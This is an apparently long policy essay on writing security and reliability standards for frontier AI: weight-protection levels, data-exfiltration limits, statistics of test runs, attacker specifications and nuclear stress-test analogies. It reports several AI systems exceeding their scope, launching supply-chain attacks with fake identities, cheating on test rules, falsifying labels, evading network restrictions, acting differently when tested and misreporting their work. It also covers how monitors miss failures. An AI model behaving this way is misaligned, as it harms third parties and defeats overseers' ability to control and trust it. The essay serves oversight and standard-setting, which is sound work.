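Training and test environments need their own requirements. On 12 October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a post on emerging challenges for frontier AI organisations. It sets out the technical practices AISI considers most urgent and how AISI will develop them with industry and others. Agents in one of AISI's own routine cyber tests had previously acted against real people and organisations. On the day of the post, ministers said AISI would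 also work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on containing such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

Four days later, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. NIST is the parent of CAISI, which is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices ask operators to give agents only the access they need, use each machine only once where possible, and limit connections to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. An auditor could check the limit on connections by comparing the network logs with the approved list. The agencies also want training to start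 only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, but an auditor can check only that the leaders signed off.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. This excludes cases where a hostile web page tricks the agent, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. A standard that borrowed the definition would need another clause for hijacked agents. The approved-address rule would help in both cases, because it restricts where an agent can connect, regardless of why it tries to. The rule also works before any damage is done, and the NCSC warned after the summer's incidents that detecting them after the fact would not be enough.

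Customer access is the hardest to secure, because the attacker may be a paying customer. Someone can send a model many questions and use the answers to reconstruct it or train an imitation. RAND's remedies include limiting how many queries one set of credentials can make, though an attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts. RAND leaves out customers who misuse the model itself, for instance to plan an attack. A standards body also has to cover this kind of misuse, which is what stress tests mostly deal with.

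Security requirements should also cover tampering and leaks of know-how. Someone who can alter a model may do more damage than someone who copies it, for example by training in a hidden instruction to favour one person. *AI Integrity* (2026) asks NIST and CAISI for voluntary standards that would trace where training data came from, require several people to authorise sensitive changes, and verify that nobody has changed the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that an employee can give away a valuable technique in a brief conversation, so the measures that protect a huge file of weights won't prevent leaks of know-how.

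### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 scheme is the most widely used starting point for protecting model weights. It sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can "likely thwart" attackers in the matching class.

RAND drew on the literature and interviews with 32 experts to work out what each level requires. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The experts helped rate how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence against a method belongs in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. For example, if criminal groups scored 1 on a method and state agencies scored 3, the defences against it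 would start at SL4. RAND adjusted the lists after further rounds of consultation.

The table shows the result. For the highest level, it lists measures proposed in a later draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
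| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant software for using the weights, approval by several people, an elite outside team of attackers |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, no personal devices nearby |
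| SL5 | The most capable agencies in their top-priority operations | No connection to outside networks, shielded buildings, two authorised people present at all times |

Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters a lot in practice because SL2 doesn't account for insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could truthfully claim SL2 even if a single disgruntled engineer could steal the weights. At SL4 the company no longer relies on software alone, but adds physical limits that a hacker can't switch off remotely.

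The levels don't specify a probability for "likely", and RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation. A state agency with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A standard would do better to set an acceptable chance of theft over a year or the life of a model.

The evidence is also weakest for the most dangerous attackers. RAND's experts largely agreed about what the three weaker classes could do, but disagreed about state agencies. Most sophisticated attackers stay hidden for years, so public cases understate what they can do. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect the weights from its own government.

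A standards body could quickly adopt RAND's security levels as a common vocabulary, but it would still have to write the standard's clauses. RAND did not intend the levels as a complete standard or a compliance scheme, and the levels don't specify which model needs which level.

### From levels to draft standards

NIST's SP 800-53 catalogues about 1,000 detailed controls for ordinary cybersecurity. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) pointed out that AI had no equivalent and proposed that NIST or an industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum write one.

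The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices is much less detailed. It mostly consists of principles, such as giving people the least access they need and requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on critical tasks. It also recommends training staff, monitoring insiders and getting independent audits even when no law requires them. These recommendations are sensible, and the two-administrator rule would be checkable if someone listed the critical tasks. The brief gives few numbers, but it suggests encrypting stored weights with a strong standard such as AES-256 and data in transit with TLS 1.2 or later. An auditor could verify both in an afternoon, but encryption doesn't stop an employee who has the key. The Forum describes the brief as a starting point that may not suit every company.

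The SL5 draft is much closer to a standard. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with security engineers from frontier labs. The task force thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for their contributions. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first version focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

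Thiergart and colleagues also quantify the attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion and the backing of a state's infrastructure. This is much easier to argue about than "a sophisticated adversary" because a company can ask whether a particular wall or vetting process would hold up against that many people for that long.

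The draft is an "overlay" on NIST's catalogue. NIST's clauses contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills them in for a particular use and adds guidance. For example, NIST requires organisations to use diverse technologies for components they choose. The draft specifies the encryption devices on links between buildings, and requires at least two from different suppliers on each link, so that one supplier's flaw doesn't expose the traffic. An auditor can check this by counting the devices and reading their labels. Companies that already follow NIST's catalogue can also see exactly what the draft adds.

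The design centres on "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that handle all work involving the weights. Only tested and digitally signed code can run there, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Other research happens outside the enclaves, on a larger network that also has no external connection.

The draft still leaves important decisions to companies. It doesn't specify how often they must test whether data can get out, or how low the data limit must be. Each company decides which of its models need SL5, and its own chief security officer or a site manager can accredit its buildings. This is reasonable for a company planning its own defences, but a shared standard would need someone independent to make these decisions.

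Some of the technical problems may not have a solution yet. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably screen training data for hidden attacks. The data limits could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites. The draft counts a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures specifically for that threat.

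In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing its own series of AI overlays, including one for AI developers. The overlays cover AI systems generally, so a frontier standard would probably still need stricter values. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, calls for a national effort to reach the top level. RAND has also proposed five separate levels for protecting know-how, based on 44 methods of attack, but it describes them as the protection a given secret would probably need and doesn't tell companies what to do.

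### Rewriting "weights are strongly protected"

The requirement "weights are strongly protected" is too vague for any company to fail. The table gives a more specific version for a model that a company uses internally. The measures draw on RAND's SL4 and the SL5 draft, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Text of the clause |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every full or partial copy of the weights of any model on the standards body's list, from the first version saved in training, wherever the company keeps it for training, research or internal use |
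| Assumed attacker | A leading state agency running a standard operation (RAND's fourth class), with help from one employee who has authorised access |
| Measure | The weights stay on isolated servers. Hardware limits the total data leaving all of those servers, so that copying out the smallest usable version would take at least 1,000 days. Two people must approve any larger transfer and any change to the limit |
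| Evidence | An inventory of copies; the hardware's settings and a year of change records; the approval records; and a report by an outside team that tried to remove a dummy file within the past six months |
| Exceptions | A named executive may suspend the limit for up to seven days, in writing, giving a reason and a substitute measure, and must tell the standards body within 24 hours. Renewal needs the body's consent |

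The main measure is the time needed to copy the weights, which is their size divided by the amount of data that can leave each day. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes but a compressed version of 500 gigabytes works nearly as well. A thief would take the compressed version, so for copying to take 1,000 days, the limit has to be 500 megabytes a day. That is still about 80 million words of plain text, which should be plenty for researchers reading a model's answers. The company has a reason to claim that its model can't be compressed, so the auditor should ask to see how well compressed versions perform.

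The word "total" also matters. If a company had 100 groups of servers, each with its own limit of 500 megabytes a day, an attacker who got into all of them could take a different piece from each and finish in ten days.

The clause leaves out the public service because a popular chatbot would quickly use up eighty million words a day, though that may be enough for a company's researchers. The public service needs a separate clause with a looser limit and other measures to make up for it, such as checking outputs for hidden data. Without it, a company could comply in full and still lose its weights through the servers that answer customers.

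The assumed attacker determines how strict the other requirements have to be. Requiring two approvals stops one dishonest employee, but not two who work together. If the drafters are worried about two, they should require three. The 1,000 days would also be too short against the SL5 attacker, who may spend years on a single operation.

Each piece of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. The settings show what the hardware should do, and the dummy-file test shows whether it does. The approval records show whether the same two people approve every request. The inventory is the weakest evidence, because a company can only list the copies it knows about, and RAND's list of attack methods includes targeting forgotten, less secure copies. The auditor should therefore search a sample of other machines, including laptops, for files large enough to be weights.

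Companies will need exceptions. If a data centre floods, staff may have to move the weights quickly, and if the standard forbids this, they will learn to ignore its rules. But seven days without a limit is easily long enough to steal everything, so companies need an effective substitute measure during that time. The SL5 draft would have staff carry large transfers on encrypted physical media, which might work here if two people escort the disks. The standards body should also track how often each company uses exceptions, because a limit that is suspended every month provides little protection.

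### Prescribing controls or prescribing outcomes

A prescriptive clause requires specific measures, such as installing two encryption devices from different suppliers, while an outcome-based clause requires a result, such as keeping a state agency from stealing the weights, and lets the company choose the method.

General cybersecurity frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements. RAND thinks this is reasonable when a company is mainly protecting its own money. It becomes a problem when a theft could harm everyone else, because companies can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security takes.

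Prescriptive rules are easy to check, but a company can follow all of them and still be insecure. An attacker needs only one method that the rules don't cover. For example, requiring two encryption devices won't stop an attacker who bribes an administrator. The rules also lead security teams to focus on passing the audit. As the rules go out of date, a company that finds a better defence may have to keep paying for the old one or ask permission to drop it.

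Outcome-based rules avoid this, but it is hard to tell whether anyone has met them. A company may not discover a theft for years. Hiring people to attack the system provides only limited evidence. If ten independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten attacks in a row would fail about one time in twenty. The hired team is also weaker than the attacker described in the clause, since nobody will spend $1 billion on an audit. Chance could therefore let a careless company pass or make a careful one fail.

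Requiring specific buildings and chips also adds to fixed costs, which burden smaller developers most. An outcome-based rule would let these developers find cheaper measures, but they would have to prove that the measures work, which takes security specialists they may not have.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which examines seven US security compliance schemes, predicts that an industry-led scheme would prescribe controls but leave companies some flexibility in how they implement them. It also predicts that the requirements would be more lenient, because strict ones would discourage companies from joining. Flexibility weakens the requirements further if a company can simply declare that its own method is as good as the prescribed one.

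A reasonable compromise is to prescribe a default control, state the outcome it is supposed to achieve, and accept an alternative only if the company shows an independent reviewer that it does at least as well. For SL1 to SL3, the standard should rely mainly on the defaults, because experts largely agree about what attackers at those levels can do. Above SL3, experts disagree and nobody can stage a full-scale test, so physical limits on data transfer are particularly useful. An auditor can calculate how long a theft through the limited connection would take without guessing how the attacker would break in, although the company still has to guard against someone carrying out the disks.

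## Writing the reliability requirements

Testers can measure a model's reliability by giving it ordinary work many times and counting the failures, so the people drafting a reliability standard don't have to guess how clever an attacker might be. The drafters have to decide what counts as a failure and how many to allow, and the testers need enough runs to show that the model stays within that limit.

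Take the bookkeeping agent that archives last year's invoices. A standard could set it five requirements, with illustrative numbers here.

| Requirement | Example for the bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Archives the right invoices and changes nothing else in at least 98% of runs, on tasks that would take a person up to an hour |
| Repeatability | Gets at least 90% of tasks right in all eight of eight runs |
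| Scope | Opens or changes anything outside the named folders in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs |
| Stopping | Starts no new action more than five seconds after the user says stop, and the operator can cut it off within a minute without its cooperation |
| Updates | A new version is not worse than the old one on any of these by more than a stated margin |

The agent has to meet all five requirements at once, because it could do well on some while failing others. An agent that did nothing would have a perfect record on scope and stopping, and one that would do anything to finish the job might have the best success rate.

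### Success rates and repeated runs

A model's success rate depends heavily on how long the tasks are. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimates about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only about one hour at 80%. A company could truthfully advertise the model as capable of 12-hour tasks, even though a customer who needed an 80% success rate could only give it tasks of about an hour.

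METR fits a curve in which shortening tasks by a given factor always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. Going from 12 hours to one hour raises the odds from 1:1 (a 50% success rate) to 4:1 (80%). If the curve held for shorter tasks, another twelvefold cut, to five minutes, would raise them to 16:1 (about 94%). These are rounded estimates for software tasks, and bookkeeping might be easier or harder. Still, a company may not be able to reach 98% just by giving its agent only short tasks.

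The test also has to use the settings and instructions that customers get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic office software, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, made unauthorised transactions 38.0% of the time. The rate fell to 7.4% after OpenAI gave the model a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. A company that tested with the policy but sold the model without it would overstate the reliability customers get. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes guidance that an international network of government AI institutes completed in July. Drafters can borrow some of that guidance's rules on comparable settings, scoring and logs.

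A reliability standard needs to count a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules, even when it gets the right result. The bookkeeping agent, for example, fails if it archives the right invoices by using a colleague's password. AISI's cybersecurity tests show how often models break rules. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters while following rules about how it may search. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%). Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. AISI reads the transcripts by hand so that cheating doesn't inflate its published scores.

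Even a carefully defined average can fail to show how an agent behaves from day to day. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all *k* runs is *p*ᵏ. At 0.9 per run, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. To succeed in all eight runs 90% of the time, the agent needs a per-run success rate of about 98.7%.

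Two agents with the same 90% average success rate can fail in different ways. One might fail at random on a tenth of its runs, whatever the task, while the other always fails on the same tenth of tasks and never on the rest. If each task is run eight times, the first agent gets every run right on about 43% of tasks, and the second on 90%. Most businesses would prefer the second, because they could learn which tasks not to give it. The first is more useful when someone can easily check the result and try again. A standard should therefore require companies to publish both the average and the share of tasks the agent gets right every time.

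### How many clean runs are enough

A perfect record in a small test proves little about reliability or security. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network for testing hacking ability. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be as low as 78%. The same arithmetic applies to reliability tests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth. A standard should fix in advance which runs testers may exclude, because companies will otherwise be tempted to blame infrastructure problems for failed runs.

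The general formula takes only a few steps. Suppose the model fails with probability *p* on each run. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

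*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, 300 runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Even with a 99.99% success rate, a service that handles a million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day. Deleting 100 databases would do far more harm than misfiling 100 invoices, so the standard should set separate limits for failures of different severity, with the strictest limits on irreversible damage.

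Thirty thousand runs are affordable if each takes a few seconds, but they may be too expensive for long tasks, which are also the tasks a company most wants an agent to do unsupervised. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 30,000 runs of one version of the model on one kind of task would cost about $5 million.

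A rule that allows no failures can also reject good models. A model that fails once in 100,000 runs is ten times more reliable than a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires, but has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. Testers can make this less likely by doing more runs and allowing a failure or two. Each row below gives the same 95% assurance that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

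| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a model with a 1 in 100,000 failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,500 | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 97% |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If a company can add runs after a failure until the total looks good enough, or repeat the whole test and report the best result, the 95% figure no longer holds.

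### When the calculation breaks down

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. Testers can easily violate this assumption by running 300 tasks a hundred times each and reporting 30,000 runs. If the model always fails on some rare kind of invoice that isn't among the 300 tasks, repeating them won't reveal it. For that kind of failure, the sample size is only 300, so the bound is about 1%, a hundred times higher than the 0.01% that 30,000 independent runs would give.

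Failures in real use also arrive together. If a supplier changes its invoice format, thousands of copies of the agent might make the same mistake on the same morning. A service that averages 100 failures a day could have none for weeks and then several thousand at once, which is much harder for its customers to absorb. Copies might also influence each other, since agents that can exchange messages can pass on each other's mistakes. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning included speculation about the presence of other agents, and about contacting them, in 43% of a sample of runs, compared with under 4% for GPT-6 Astra.

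The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real use. The evaluation company Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, which involved labelling data. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, the model falsified no labels. By the rule of three, its failure rate should be below about 1 in 6,700. But in 10,000 baseline runs it falsified labels 17 times, or about 1 in 590. Both results can be right because the bound applies only to the prompt with the explanation, and customers rarely include one like it.

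The best remedy is to draw the tasks from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent and replayed them with simulated tools. An automated monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. At a million tasks a day, those rates would produce about 630 and 1,350 daily flags. The rates may not hold in wider use, because OpenAI's engineers don't work like most customers. A flag also isn't a confirmed failure.

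Replaying real tasks doesn't fully solve the problem, since a model may recognise the replay. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The rate was 41% to 51% in Apollo's tests, depending on how long the model could reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. That seems right for deception, since a model has a reason to behave differently when watched, but whether the model recognises a test matters less when measuring arithmetic errors.

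The testers also have to notice the failures. If they catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and 30,000 apparently clean runs support only an upper bound of 1 in 5,000. OpenAI's monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include anything incriminating there. An auditor can estimate the catch rate by slipping known failures into the records and counting how many the graders find.

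### Staying within scope

In September 2026 AISI published the clearest evidence so far of how badly a capable agent can exceed its instructions. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The model was supposed to attack only the exercise, but in 29.2% of runs it completed a supply-chain attack on outside software, slipping malicious code into a project that other people's programs depend on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive the project's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

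The test conditions differed from normal use. Every target was simulated, with other language models standing in for the systems and people GPT-6 Astra contacted, and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block this kind of activity. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5, so its result of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The 29.2% figure comes from hard exercises that AISI designed to bring out this behaviour, which would probably be much rarer in bookkeeping.

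AISI also can't be sure how GPT-6 Astra would have behaved if the targets had been real. The model often considered whether they were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew nobody could be hurt, the result is much less worrying. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that its targets are fake isn't much protection. A scope requirement should apply whether or not the agent believes its targets are real.

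The wording of the instructions made a big difference. OpenAI's system card gives separate counts from AISI's evaluation, which aren't directly comparable with the 29.2%. When the instructions did not mention internet access, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.3%. Unclear wording may have mattered outside simulations too. In another AISI test, agents reached real systems when nobody had told them explicitly how they could use the open internet. OpenAI says AISI considers this a possible cause.

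The clause on permission needs equally careful wording. GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 81% of runs, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A human contractor might also read "use your best judgement" as some freedom to act, but would be unlikely to read it as freedom to invent identities. The clause should list everything the agent may touch and forbid everything else. It should also name the people who can extend the list and state that silence or an automatic reply never extends it.

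Even with good wording, a standards body shouldn't rely on a single scope test, because two tests can rank the same models differently. GPT-6 Astra looked much more dangerous than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's test, but much safer in OpenAI's. OpenAI placed a vulnerable service next to some very hard hacking problems and watched whether the models would attack the service to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

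Ability may be part of the explanation, since a more capable model is more likely to finish a complicated attack that it starts. Testers should count attempts as well as completed attacks. OpenAI's test was also narrow, with only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that a zero on it doesn't show that the model would respect other limits. A standard could require several scope tests and apply its limit to the worst result rather than the average, because an average of 0% and 29.2% would describe neither test.

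### Stopping when told

A stop requirement has to cover both whether the agent obeys an order to stop and whether the operator can halt it if it doesn't. OpenAI tested something close to the first of these by starting each run just after a second model had blocked one of the agent's commands, with an instruction not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying much the same command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But when the obstacle was less direct, such as an "access denied" error, GPT-6 Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but the results suggest that a test consisting only of clear orders to stop would overstate an agent's obedience.

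The operator's part is easier to measure. On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A standard could set a maximum time from alert to halt and have an auditor test it with unannounced drills. It also needs to define how to stop safely. An agent that halts halfway through moving the invoices might leave some of them in neither folder, so the standard could give it a limited time to finish or reverse its current step.

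### Keeping behaviour steady after an update

Customers build their work around a model's behaviour, and an update can make the model more capable but less dependable. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. In some tests, the model continued without asking permission or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

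The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a job is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. A standard that measured only completed tasks would have credited GPT-6.1 Astra's improvement without detecting the problem that led OpenAI to hold it back.

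OpenAI deserves credit for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to sell, but outsiders can't tell what standard it applied. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The new model's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds related to one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The new fault may have been much milder, but without a published limit nobody outside OpenAI can check.

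A workable clause would give the old and new versions of a model the same tasks and limit how much worse the new one may be on each requirement separately. Requiring unchanged behaviour would be too strict, since any useful update changes something. Separate limits matter because a model can improve overall and still get worse on one requirement. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew fewer flags overall than GPT-5.6 Sol but more for searching for passwords and other credentials. The clause should also count the tasks that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old version passes 95 tasks out of 100 and the new one passes 96, but three of its four failures are on tasks that used to work. The average has gone up, but the product no longer works for a customer who depends on those three tasks.

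The comparison needs many tasks if failures are rare. With 54,218 tasks, OpenAI could be fairly confident that the gap between 34 and 73 serious flags reflected a real difference between the models. With 1,000 tasks, the same rates would have produced about one flag for each model.

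## Choosing the worst case to test against

"Worst case" means little without limits on the attacker. An attacker with unlimited money, staff and time could train a dangerous model from scratch, so a developer would learn nothing about its own model by testing against that attacker. The limits belong in the adversary specification, the written description of the attacker.

Company policies mostly leave these limits vague. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. The coding start-up Magic was unusually specific, describing someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing power. Google DeepMind referred to "well-resourced state actors" without giving figures, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia didn't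 describe an attacker. Several companies also promise realistic testing, but testers can't judge whether five attempts or a hundred would be realistic unless they know what kind of attacker to assume.

### Describing the attacker

Zhang proposes rating attackers on six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | A middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Writes prompts in an ordinary chat window | Builds software around a model | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
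| Knowledge of the subject | None | Some specific expertise | Mastery |
| Organisation | One to four people who do everything | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | 100 people or more, with formal records |
| Infrastructure | What anyone can buy or download | A university or company laboratory | Large permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A week to a month | Over six months |

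The money tiers are based on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. These figures are only a rough guide to attacks that use AI, because a capable model might let a group do for $50,000 what used to cost $1 million.

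Describing attackers by separate attributes helps because two who both sound "moderately capable" can call for very different tests. Zhang gives the example of a microbiology graduate student who works alone and has a university laboratory, several months and less than $1,000. The student already knows the biology, so the test should measure whether the model helps with planning, and the participants should have real expertise. Another example is a gang of five criminals with more money, less knowledge of their target and only a few days. Their test should measure whether the model speeds up research on the target.

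Tiers still leave room for disagreement. Zhang describes the gang's infrastructure as rented but puts it in the tier for infrastructure that attackers own. Two auditors could easily put the same infrastructure in different tiers and then run different tests. Stress tests should therefore use numbers instead of tiers wherever possible.

The specification also needs three details that the six attributes leave out. The first is the attackers' aim, because a thief usually wants to avoid being noticed, while a saboteur may not care. The second is their access, which could be through the public interface, an insider's account, or a copy of the weights. The third is which other models they may use, because attackers can use a closed frontier model for steps that look harmless and a less restricted open-weight model for the rest. The specification should also fix a date for this list, because the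 available models improve every few months.

### The design-basis threat for nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have long written this kind of specification. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had one in its regulations since 1979, called the design-basis threat. It defines the most severe attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains.

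The public text describes the attackers in general terms, as well-trained people with military skills who may use force, stealth or deception. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, they can attack in one group or several, through one entrance or many. The details are secret, but the NRC says it bases them on realistic assessments of how terrorist groups operate.

The NRC decides how severe an attack to assume, but Congress has told it what to consider. A 2005 law required the agency to revise the assumed threat and consider at least twelve factors, including the September 11 attacks and the possibility of several coordinated teams with many members (Federal Register, 2007). World Nuclear News reported in *NRC updates terrorism regulations* that the revised version covered attacks by land, water and internet, and attackers willing to die, but not attacks from the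 air.

The NRC left out aircraft because it considered stopping them a job for the military and other federal agencies. This is a sensible way to limit a worst case, because there are attacks a private company can't stop. An AI standards body could likewise decide that no developer has to defeat a foreign intelligence service alone. But somebody else then has to deal with the excluded attack, and with AI it isn't always clear who.

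The NRC tests nuclear plants with mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. Its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* (July 2024) describes how they work. Inspectors study the plant's security plan and earlier inspection reports, then design commando-style attacks on its weak points. The mock attackers try to reach key equipment while the plant's guards try to stop them. A second set of guards handles the plant's actual security during the exercise. The attacks continue over three days and nights so the attackers can try different methods and targets. Only the attackers and the inspectors know the plan, according to an NRC blog post (2013).

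The NRC also checks the attackers. Before September 2001, plants often drew them from their own guard force, other plants or the state police, and their quality varied. The NRC now requires attackers to be trained to its standards and keeps their work separate from the plant guards' work. Serving members of the US Special Operations Forces help write the scenarios and judge the attackers' performance, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. AI testing needs the same check, since unskilled attackers can make an unsafe model look safe.

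Force-on-force exercises aren't quite stress tests in the sense used here. An older NRC fact sheet, *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, described them as "not pass/fail inspections". Plants must promptly fix significant weaknesses, but losing one exercise doesn't close a plant.

Critics have mostly argued that the threat is too mild or out of date. On its blog All Things Nuclear, the Union of Concerned Scientists urged the NRC to replace two outdated documents that help define adequate protection. More troubling, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2006 that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft of the threat after the nuclear industry objected. This gave the impression that the staff had based the threat on what the industry could reasonably defend against instead of what terrorists might bring.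 The temptation to do this would be stronger in a body that an industry runs itself.

### The Federal Reserve's severely adverse scenario

The Federal Reserve tests large banks against an economic downturn rather than an attacker. The Board of Governors writes a "severely adverse" scenario that sets paths for unemployment, house prices, share prices, interest rates and other variables. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose by 5.9 percentage points to 10%, house prices fell by 33% and commercial property prices fell by 30%.

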